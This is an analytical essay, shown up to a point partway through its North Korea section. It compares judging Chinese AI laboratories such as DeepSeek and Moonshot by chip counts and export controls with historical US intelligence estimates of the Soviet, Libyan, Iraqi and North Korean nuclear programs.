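# Misjudging State and State-Adjacent AI Capacity by Counting Hardware

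## What AI capacity means and why chips are used to measure it

Outsiders often start by counting chips, the specialized processors on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, when they assess what a country or laboratory can do in AI. This practice came into doubt in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that ranked with the leading American systems. It had released V3, a strong general-purpose model, a few weeks earlier. American law restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and observers had thought the company was short of hardware. Some now suspected that it had chips nobody had counted, and others that its methods or staff were better than anyone had recognized. According to *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), the public debate focused more on training data and computing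 power than on the staff. Did counting chips mislead these observers? And had intelligence agencies made the same mistake decades earlier, when they counted uranium and machinery to judge who could build a nuclear bomb?

### Matching a model, advancing the frontier, serving users

AI capacity is what an organization or country can train, improve and run over a given period. A model's test score measures only one product on one date. R1's scores proved that DeepSeek could make a very good model, but not that it could make a better one six months later or run the model for a hundred million people at once.

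The least demanding of these abilities is matching a model someone else has already built. The follower knows it can be done, can read whatever the leader has published, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Matching a model also gets easier over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. The same improvements also let developers with larger budgets get more performance from the budget they already had (the "performance effect"). In the paper's illustration of three developers with unequal budgets, the largest reaches a new capability first, while the two smaller ones improve but still fall short of it.

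Suppose that training methods double in efficiency every year, and that a certain model took 100 units of computing power to train. Two years later, a laboratory with only 25 units can match that model's performance. But a laboratory with 100 units, still four times as many, can by then train a model that would have taken 400 under the old methods.

Advancing the frontier means building a model better than any that exists, and it takes chips for much more than the final training run. Researchers have to try many ideas that fail, and each trial uses chip time. Serving users also takes chip time, which grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between customers and research.

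A single release is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can match others, but much weaker evidence that it can lead them. It may be no evidence at all that the laboratory can serve users, particularly if the model is open-weight. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. Anyone with enough chips can download and run such a model, so its popularity may depend on other companies' hardware.

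### Chips, training compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to perform the vast numbers of parallel multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its H100 cost about $34,000 at release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Leading AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

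Engineers call one of these multiplications or additions a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. That total depends on how many chips the developer used, how fast each one works, how long the training ran, and how much of that time the chips spent calculating instead of waiting for data. So two laboratories with the same number of chips can use quite different amounts of training compute.

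Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods abroad, here advanced chips and the tools for making them. The American controls on China have changed often. As Epoch AI recounts, the earliest rules covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. In October 2022 the government broadly restricted advanced AI chips. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The newest rule, from November 2026, restricts shipments to data centers in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese companies have been renting computing power to train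 models, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Any statement about what hardware a Chinese laboratory can get therefore needs a date and should cover rented chips as well as owned ones.

### State-run and state-adjacent laboratories

A state-run laboratory belongs to the government or works under its direct management. The Beijing Academy of AI is a Chinese example. *Built and Owned* (2026), an ownership study by WireScreen, a firm that analyzes corporate records, includes the academy's president among the heads of the state laboratories. A state-adjacent organization is privately owned but open to state funding, direction or pressure.

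Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, shows how hard the second category can be to see. Its share register lists thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced who owns those shareholders and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent stake, the largest holder being the national pension fund. The state can also pressure a company without owning shares in it. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that in April 2026 China's top economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to take American capital without clearance.

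DeepSeek also belongs in the state-adjacent category, though in January 2025 it was close to the private end. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and used the money to fund the laboratory. WireScreen's *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies* reports that he holds 84 percent of the company, which officially grew on private capital. But it also had official ties. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* notes that in 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was among thirty organizations chosen to draft a national plan for data security standards, and that Liang advised the State Council, China's cabinet, at a forum in January 2025.

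State money came later, in DeepSeek's outside funding rounds of 2026. State investors supplied about 2 percent of the first round, in June. They supplied about 27 percent of the second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan that autumn, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The vehicle holding the new investors' shares owns 17.3 percent of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If shares are proportional to investment, the state investors in that round hold a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek. 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that they get no votes for it. These investments don't show that the state was backing DeepSeek in January 2025, when an analyst looking for a Chinese government program might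 have had little reason to look hard at a hedge fund's side project in Hangzhou.

### Why analysts count chips

AI chips leave evidence when they are made, sold and used. Epoch AI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, so most of the supply passes through a single set of factories before it appears in sales and trade figures. A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need around 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site of that size is hard to hide from people who study construction permits, power connections and satellite photographs.

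Chips are also comparable across borders. Analysts can convert different chip models into a common unit, such as the number of H100s that would do the same work, and then compare an American company with a Chinese one. No such unit exists for the quality of a research team. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, group these advantages under four properties: computing power is detectable, quantifiable, produced by a concentrated supply chain, and excludable, meaning that a government can restrict access to physical chips far more easily than access to ideas. Among possible policy tools, they list using public information about computing power to estimate what an actor's AI can do, now and in future.

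Chips get much of their attention in Washington because they are excludable. Export controls act on hardware, so the officials who write and enforce them need to know where the hardware is. But neither this need nor the fact that chips are easy to see establishes that the number of chips predicts what a laboratory will achieve. The argument for prediction has to rest on the link between computing power and results, which is strong. Sastry and colleagues cite research in which the general performance of language models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Companies spend accordingly, and chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown.

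DeepSeek, though famous for doing much with few resources, also wanted much more money for hardware in 2026. It doubled the target of its second funding round while the round was under way. 智东西 attributes the increase to the rising price of Nvidia's high-end chips and to the company's wish to protect itself against a collapse of the AI boom.

### What the count leaves out, and how it goes wrong

Sastry and colleagues describe AI as the product of data, algorithms and compute, combined by people with the right expertise, and they state that compute alone does not determine capabilities. A chip count measures only compute. It leaves out the staff, the managers who decide which researchers get machine time and which projects stop, and the research culture, such as whether people share failed results or whether a junior employee can pursue an odd idea. It also leaves out methods, which can change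 how much capability each chip yields. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors worked with about as much data and compute as had been available before, so an observer who tracked only hardware would have missed the advance.

Outsiders can recover some of what chip counts leave out. Laboratories publish papers that name their researchers, whose careers an outsider can then trace. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice rather than from documents or equipment, is much harder to observe from abroad.

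An estimate of capacity drawn from materials or equipment, and not from results, is an input-based estimate. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

estimated capacity = counted inputs × assumed yield per unit of input

The yield depends on staff, management, culture and methods, but analysts usually assume, without saying so, that a laboratory is about average or about as good as those in their own country. They can then underestimate an organization that gets unusually much out of few inputs, and overestimate one that has many inputs but leaves its machines idle or has inexperienced people running them. For example, if a laboratory has 10,000 chips and methods three times as efficient as those of a rival with 20,000, the chip count puts the rival ahead two to one, although the smaller laboratory leads three to two in effective terms.

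The chip count itself can also be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Chips rented abroad add to the uncertainty.

This makes a surprise like DeepSeek's hard to interpret. If a laboratory does better than estimated, the analyst may have undercounted its chips or underrated its people, and the result alone does not show which. The first error calls for better counting, and the second for less reliance on counting. Zegart and Johnston (2025), who stress the neglect of people in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, still call export controls and investment in computing necessary but insufficient.

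### What it takes to build a nuclear weapon

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and understanding those cases requires a little physics. A bomb needs at least a few kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. The two main ways to get it both start with uranium ore.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or 7 kilograms per metric ton, is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment uses the slight difference in weight between the two to raise the proportion of uranium-235, typically to around 90 percent for weapons. Early plants pumped uranium gas through long series of porous barriers, and later ones spun it in centrifuges. Both methods require a large installation, specialized parts and operators who have learned to keep it running.

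Bomb builders can avoid enrichment by using plutonium. Inside a reactor that runs on natural uranium, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the intensely radioactive used fuel. The builders still need a weapon design that brings the material together before the first energy released blows it apart. They can fire one piece of enriched uranium into another, as in a gun, but plutonium requires implosion, in which explosives compress the material evenly from all sides, and this takes far more experiment to get right.

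Analysts can count ore, reactors and enrichment plants to estimate the maximum number of bombs a state could build, though the skill of its operators and designers is hard to count. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium, but the analogy is loose in one important respect. Good designers can reduce the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but physics sets a minimum below which there is no explosion. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training a model to a given level of performance, and the compute required has kept falling as methods improve. A shortage of chips is therefore a weaker reason to rule out a capable model from a laboratory than a shortage of plutonium is to rule out a bomb.

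## Nuclear estimates built on counted ore and equipment

Between 1946 and 1949, American intelligence relied largely on uranium supplies and industrial equipment to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, analysts had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date.

### The Soviet forecasts, 1946 to 1949

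The first forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which belonged to the Central Intelligence Group and then to its successor, the CIA. At the end of 1947 a committee of several agencies, with a CIA chairman, took over the work. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, trace the dates through declassified reports:

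| Date of report | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | no date given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | no date given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 (after the test) | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

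Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. The 1946 estimate gave a range that began only four months after the actual test, and it included a warning that any such projection was "at best educated guesswork". Two years of further analysis moved the favored date to the far end of that range. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible" (Hillenkoetter, 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

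### Why the analysts relied on ore

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime American bomb project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. Soviet secrecy made this impossible. By March 1948, according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was leaving the country. So the analysts relied on what they could estimate from outside, such as industrial capacity, plant size and, above all, uranium.

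Analysts estimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply from prewar geological surveys, which correctly showed no high-grade ore but missed poor, usable deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviets were mining by 1946. According to Steury, Soviet producers often had to use ore containing only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly of ore with 50 percent or more. An Anglo-American trust also took control of sources in other countries. The analysts had no direct evidence of the Ural mines, but they knew the Soviets were searching for uranium because they had reports of a German mine director prospecting near Tashkent.

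The count grew as new mines became known, mostly in occupied or allied countries. In a note accompanying the estimate of July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department put Soviet supplies at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. He attributed 470 to 700 tons to Saxony, Czechoslovakia and other places abroad, and only 100 to 150 tons to the Soviet Union itself. He expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year and the Czechoslovak ones between 1955 and 1957.

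Export restrictions made the analysts more confident. From April 1946 the United States blocked sales of equipment that might help the Soviets produce uranium. In a March 1948 report, the CIA assumed that the restrictions were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity for lack of laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the forecasts slipped to 1953 or later. Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who had worked on the estimates, was less sure about the restrictions in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973). American officials had stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany partly because of his group's reports, but he could not say whether this slowed the Soviet program at all. He was certain only that it pushed Soviet-bloc industry to make a wider range of goods for itself.

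### From ore to a date

To get from materials to a date for a Soviet bomb, the analysts used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb thirty-one and a half months later, in July 1945. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the June report called "the absolute lower limit".

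The first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas Day 1946, as Lowenhaupt later learned. Counting thirty-one and a half months from there leads to early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. On this calculation, American experience predicted the Soviet timeline remarkably well, although Steury argues that it was not a valid guide. The close match probably involved some luck, since the Soviets had a war-damaged economy to contend with and stolen American secrets to help them. The analysts' earliest date was wrong mainly because they began counting about six months too late. Their most probable date was wrong because they then added another three and a half years, expecting the Soviets to be slower than the Americans, mainly due to shortages of ore and equipment. They had some further basis for this expectation, a report that the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the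 lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

A shortage of ore was a poor reason to predict a later date for the first bomb, however. The analysts expected a Soviet reactor to yield between 200 and 400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium. The first American plutonium bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so one bomb would need the plutonium from 15 to 30 tons of uranium, on top of the fuel needed to fill the reactor. The analysts estimated that initially filling two large reactors would take 200 tons. Their June 1947 report estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium. Even that estimate, which was much too low, gave the Soviets enough uranium to start a reactor and make a bomb.

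The ore supply limited the number of bombs that could follow the first. In the memorandum of July 1948, the CIA raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile after geologists persuaded it that its figure for Soviet ore reserves was too low. The new maximum was 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. The agency did not change its forecast of when the first bomb would come. The British Joint Intelligence Committee, however, forecast a bomb by January 1951 primarily because it thought uranium was scarce.

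### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence that the ore figure was wrong came from a chemical plant. Heating a uranium compound with calcium can produce uranium metal for reactor fuel, because the calcium takes up the oxygen or fluorine. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. By mid-January other sources had confirmed this and put the quantity at 30 tons a month. Steury says this was the amount shipped, but Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, says it was the amount the Soviets required.

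American firms were making only 3 to 5 tons of calcium metal a year for purposes other than atomic energy. German industry had used much more during the war, including about 5 tons a month for radio tubes and 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings, so the quantity alone might have had an innocent explanation. But only nuclear work could explain the purity the Soviets wanted. The plant had to distill the calcium to reach it, and the Soviets set tight limits on boron and other elements that absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, limits that a maker of bearings would have no reason to set.

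More evidence arrived during 1947. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had fled to the West after a job interview in Elektrostal, a town near Moscow, reported that a team under Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium there on an industrial scale. Riehl's company had made Germany's uranium metal during the war. An agent at Bitterfeld supplied documents for three rail cars of calcium that left for Elektrostal on 26 July. By the end of the year an American laboratory had tested samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for atomic work.

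Lowenhaupt explains in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) that 30 tons of calcium a month is enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. Freeing one atom of uranium takes two atoms of calcium, and a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium could in theory yield almost three tons of uranium. The analysts assumed two tons to allow for waste. At 720 tons of uranium a year, the Soviets would have used up all the uranium the June 1947 report estimated they had, including 2,200 tons still in the ground, in less than four years. Either they were building far more capacity than they could use or they had more ore than the surveys showed.

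The June 1947 report recognized that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But it objected that the Soviets did not have enough ore for so large a project, and concluded that the program was going badly. The size of the project could just as well have been taken as evidence of larger ore reserves. Lowenhaupt later called the report's reasoning hubris. He wrote that nobody had considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the American ore figure might be too low.

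The calcium and ore estimates still conflicted in mid-1949. The stock of distilled calcium had reached 680 tons, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts again lowered their estimate of the program to fit the ore, and assumed a single graphite reactor of 250 megawatts or one that used heavy water. The first Soviet production reactor was even smaller, at 100 megawatts, but others soon followed. By the mid-1950s their total power had reached perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts, well above what even the calcium had suggested in 1947.

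### Why the ore figure prevailed

Steury's explanation is that most of the analysts were scientists who trusted hard data over informants' reports. The survey figures looked like measurements, while the calcium figures came from agents and from engineers with secrets to sell. This is plausible, but it understates the strength of the calcium evidence. The analysts had shipping papers, chemical samples and wartime aerial photographs of the plant that matched the production figures.

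Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, holds that ORE failed to consider the calcium reports. That seems too strong, since the June 1947 report discusses them. Houghton puts much of the blame on the organization of American intelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission kept information from the CIA, and the CIA's leaders gave their scientific staff little support. The clearest sign of this disorder is the forecast of 20 September 1949, which repeated the mid-1953 date seventeen days after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test. Such disorder can explain why an old date stayed in circulation, but not why the same people, with both the calcium reports and the ore figures in front of them in June 1947, relied on the ore figures.

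Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, wrote a post-mortem within a week of Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test. Houghton mainly cites its complaints about uncooperative agencies and poor collection. Steury highlights its complaint that the estimates of Soviet uranium had rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. All of these complaints seem justified.

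The analysts also gave too much weight to heavy water, another material they could observe. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either very pure graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow its neutrons. By July 1949 American intelligence had proof of large-scale Soviet heavy-water production but had not heard even a rumor about suitable graphite. Arneson wrote that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, the size of their stock would rule out a bomb before mid-1951, though he did not exclude a graphite reactor. In fact the Soviets had chosen graphite for speed, as the head of their program told Stalin in 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The strict Soviet specifications for calcium also suggested graphite, because heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities, and Lowenhaupt found it odd that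 nobody had drawn this conclusion.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly true of the mid-1950 date. The committee's chairman answered by reading out the mid-1953 date, which was wrong by almost four years. Spying accounts for part of the gap. ORE did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from it, but Burr reports that it saved them a year or two. On Burr's figure, they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, still well before mid-1953.

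Counting materials could be useful. Calcium, which the analysts could also count by the ton, was a better guide than the ore surveys because it showed what the program was consuming, while the surveys showed what geologists had happened to find before the war. The analysts also had the names and specialties of the German scientists working for the Soviets, but judged that the lack of good ore canceled out any advantage these scientists brought.

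### Libya, 1999 to 2003

Half a century later, American analysts made the opposite error. Their estimates of Libya's nuclear program are unusually easy to check, because the Libyan government gave up the program in December 2003 and let inspectors in. *Case Study: Libya* (WMD Commission, 2005) compares the estimates with what the inspectors found. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

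Before 1999, the analysts had considered Libya inept. It had no high-technology industry and no trained body of scientists, and sanctions made it hard to buy complete weapons systems. In 1999 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American assessment, gave 2015 as the earliest date for a Libyan nuclear bomb.

By 2000 American intelligence had learned that Libya was buying centrifuge technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nearly everything a state needed to enrich uranium. It later learned that the network had supplied a weapon design. A new estimate in 2001 made the earliest date 2007, eight years earlier than before. The Commission could not publish the intelligence behind this change, so the analysts may have had better reasons for it than the public account shows.

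Inspectors arrived in January 2004 and largely confirmed the inventory. They removed centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), an entire uranium conversion plant, and the weapon designs. The American agencies had also correctly identified key people in the program. But the inspections showed that the 2007 date was unrealistic, as a new National Intelligence Estimate acknowledged later that year. The old estimate had not accounted for the Libyans' difficulties, and the Commission suggests that slow progress may have been one reason their leader, Muammar Qadafi, abandoned the program.

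Owning enrichment equipment is a poor guide to when a state will have a nuclear weapon. Each centrifuge separates only a little uranium at a time, so an enrichment plant links large numbers of them in series. The operators have to balance the rotors, keep air out of the system and replace the machines that fail. The enriched uranium then has to be turned into metal and built into a weapon. The Commission calls the ability to make such parts work together systems integration, which a buyer cannot order from a supplier.

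The Commission found that analysts "often equated procurement activity with weapons system capability", which it called a fundamental error. It gave several causes. Intelligence collectors sent in a disproportionate amount of material on purchases, which may have led analysts to overrate its importance. Technical analysts had little training or experience in judging systems integration, and many had a weak grasp of the scientific and industrial base that a weapons program needs. Their employers also tended to reward frequent reports on current events, which left little time to build this knowledge. In 2001 and 2002, CIA analysts organized workshops to simulate what the changes in Libya's program might mean, but managers gave them limited support.

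The 2007 date is less clearly wrong than the mid-1953 date for the Soviet bomb. The analysts gave it as the earliest possible date, assuming Libya received foreign help, and the CIA added in 2002 that technical problems could cause delays. Libya then stopped its program, so nobody can know when it would have succeeded. Part of the Commission's complaint was that the analysts told policymakers when Libya "could" have a bomb without saying how likely this was, which let readers treat a worst case as a forecast.

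Estimates of Libya's chemical weapons erred in both directions. Working from its production capacity and access to raw materials, analysts had concluded that Libya might have made up to about 100 tons of mustard agent, roughly four times the 24 or so tons it declared. They had also estimated that it had made around 1,000 aerial bombs for chemical agents, less than a third of the more than 3,500 it declared, all of which were unfilled.

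The Commission still judged the Libyan work mostly a success. American intelligence had penetrated Khan's network and knew what Libya was buying. It had tracked a ship carrying centrifuge parts, which led to the seizure of the cargo and helped persuade Qadafi to open the program to inspection. A good inventory is enough for purposes like these, because an official who wants to stop a shipment needs to know what is on board but not how well the buyer's engineers would have used it.

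### Two errors in opposite directions

In both cases the analysts judged the whole program by the input they could measure best and discounted evidence that did not fit. For the Soviet Union they relied on ore and set aside the evidence about calcium. For Libya they relied on purchased equipment, and their calculation of the date no longer accounted for the industrial weakness that had dominated their earlier estimates.

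The same commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) describes a more extreme example. In 2002 most American agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminum tubes to build centrifuges. The tubes matched, in dimensions and material, those used in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and treated Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as a cover story. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

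A nuclear estimate of this kind can be treated as a count of inputs multiplied by an assumed yield. Analysts underestimated the Soviet program because their ore count was too low and they expected the Soviets to work much more slowly than the Americans had. In Libya's case, the equipment inventory was about right, but analysts overestimated the program because they expected far too much from the people who had to use the equipment.

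This makes the method hard to fix with a general rule. An analyst who had learned from 1949 to assume that rivals are more capable than they look would have done worse on Libya. American agencies seem to have made a similar mistake with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought, and according to the Commission this discovery strongly influenced their later assessments. By 2002 they were treating even contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

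## Nuclear estimates that judged the organization, and the overall record

Analysts who distrust counts of ore and centrifuges can try to judge the people who will use them. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, developed a theory for doing this and applied it to North Korea in 2008, about a year and a half after the country's first nuclear test. He thought North Korea might never have a working nuclear arsenal. By the end of 2017 it had set off a device far more powerful than its first, probably a hydrogen bomb, and tested intercontinental missiles.

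### How management speeds or slows a bomb project

Hymans (2012), in *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, argues that the speed of a bomb project depends mainly on how well motivated its many scientists, engineers and technicians are. In this account, leaders help when they appeal to the workers' national pride and leave technical decisions to them, but do harm when they try to direct the technical work themselves.

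Whether leaders interfere depends on the kind of state they run. Hymans takes his categories from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and professional standards shield officials from political orders, so a leader who overrules the engineers breaks a norm and faces consequences. Under neopatrimonial rule, leaders govern through personal loyalty and favor, formal institutions are weak, and officials expect interference. Hymans explains in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the more such leaders want the bomb, the more they are likely to interfere, which slows the project.

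*Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (Hymans, 2008) describes how neopatrimonial rulers damage their nuclear programs. They motivate people with bribes and threats, set rival groups against each other, and micromanage instead of delegating. They drive out their best scientists and promote political loyalists. They keep changing the technical plan, which wastes earlier work, and exhaust the staff with crash programs and unreasonable deadlines.

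These losses are hard to repair because a leader who dismisses an experienced team also loses its tacit knowledge, the practical skill it built up in tasks such as balancing centrifuge rotors or casting plutonium. Hymans cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued that the world could in effect "uninvent" nuclear weapons if it let the communities of weapons researchers dissolve. Every nuclear program after the American one took longer. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery attributes this to the difficulty of moving nuclear ideas and equipment from one setting to another, according to the Wilson Center profile *Alexander H. Montgomery*. Libya, for example, left much of its imported centrifuge equipment in the packing crates.

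The historical pattern gives the theory some support. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts seventeen serious nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about seventeen years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, later projects should have gone faster, because knowledge and equipment had spread. Money doesn't explain the slowdown either, since the states that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans also gives little credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections and export controls became formidable only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began.

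But seventeen cases are too few to isolate the effect of management. Most of the early projects belonged to developed countries, which had better institutions but also more industry and more scientists. Hymans's best answer is that two poor countries, China and India, succeeded fairly quickly. India fits his theory more easily than China does, because it had inherited a strong civil service from British rule and its scientists dominated the project.

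### Mao's China, Iraq and Yugoslavia

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, nine years after starting work and three years ahead of its original target. The country was poor and diplomatically isolated, and Mao Zedong distrusted experts and bureaucracies. But the general in charge of the project, Nie Rongzhen, valued expertise above political reliability and described himself as the scientists' servant. Powerful figures in the army and the Communist Party protected the project from Mao, though Hymans thinks they barely succeeded. If Nie had merely met the original target date, the bomb would still have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. The authorities sent leading scientists from China's nuclear submarine project to work in places such as pig farms, and Hymans expects that the bomb's designers would have been treated the same way.

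Iraq's project began well. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released the country's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge. The attack had also left the staff eager to succeed. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. Hibbs (2013) writes in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, that Kamel abruptly switched the main effort from electromagnetic enrichment to centrifuges in 1987. Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the rotor cracked on its first test run.

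By the Gulf War, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over ten years and had produced no weapons-grade uranium. But inspectors found large, well-equipped secret sites, and many observers concluded that Iraq had been within months of a bomb. This discovery later led American agencies to expect the worst of Saddam. Hymans argues that the observers' conclusion was itself a misjudgment, because they had again mistaken equipment for progress. He accepts that a motivated, professional team could probably have built a bomb with that equipment within a couple of years, but he thinks Iraq no longer had such a team by 1991.

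Yugoslavia lost its scientists in another way. Josip Broz Tito had supported nuclear research since the 1940s, and after India's test in 1974 he ordered his generals to build a bomb. Many young Yugoslavs had trained at leading laboratories in Western Europe and North America, and an outsider who counted their qualifications would have rated the program highly. But they had learned that they could have better careers abroad and that many scientists they admired found nuclear weapons repugnant. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed in touch with Western colleagues and campaigned against the bomb. Thousands of scientists and engineers left, including key members of Tito's original nuclear team, and the project failed.

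These histories are persuasive about the past, but they also show how hard it would be to forecast with the theory. An analyst in 1960 who classed Mao's China as neopatrimonial would have predicted failure. To get the answer right, the analyst would have needed to know about Nie and his protectors, and such facts are among the hardest to learn about a secret project. Hindsight also affects the evidence, because the historians who credit Nie with genius know that his bomb worked, and people who worked for a failed project have good reason to blame the boss.

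### North Korea: the 2008 assessment

Hymans made his forecast about North Korea before the outcome was known. Most other analysts were counting plutonium. International inspectors had found that North Korea separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in 1989, 1990 and 1991, possibly enough for one or two bombs. By 2008 the usual estimate was enough for at least five. Many analysts therefore assumed that North Korea could build a working arsenal whenever it wished, and interpreted the lack of a test before 2006 as restraint.

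Hymans thought the absence of a test could just as well be a sign of failure. He objected that a weapon needs many precise components besides plutonium, which have to work together and fit on a missile, and that analysts ignored the management this requires because it was hard to quantify. He classed the Kim family's government as an extreme form of neopatrimonial rule, in which the ruler runs the state as a family business. He thought its closest parallel was Romania under Nicolae Ceausescu, another industrialized communist dictatorship that had secretly extracted plutonium. Ceausescu's wife, Elena, ran science policy and devoted much of her energy to replacing the academy of sciences with institutes full of loyalists who would support her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Romania never came close to a bomb, although Western countries were eager to sell it nuclear technology.

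His most direct evidence about North Korea was its nuclear test of 9 October 2006. Most estimates put the yield at 0.2 to 1 kiloton, equivalent to 200 to 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, and North Korea had reportedly told China to expect 4 kilotons. Every other country's first test had reached at least several kilotons.

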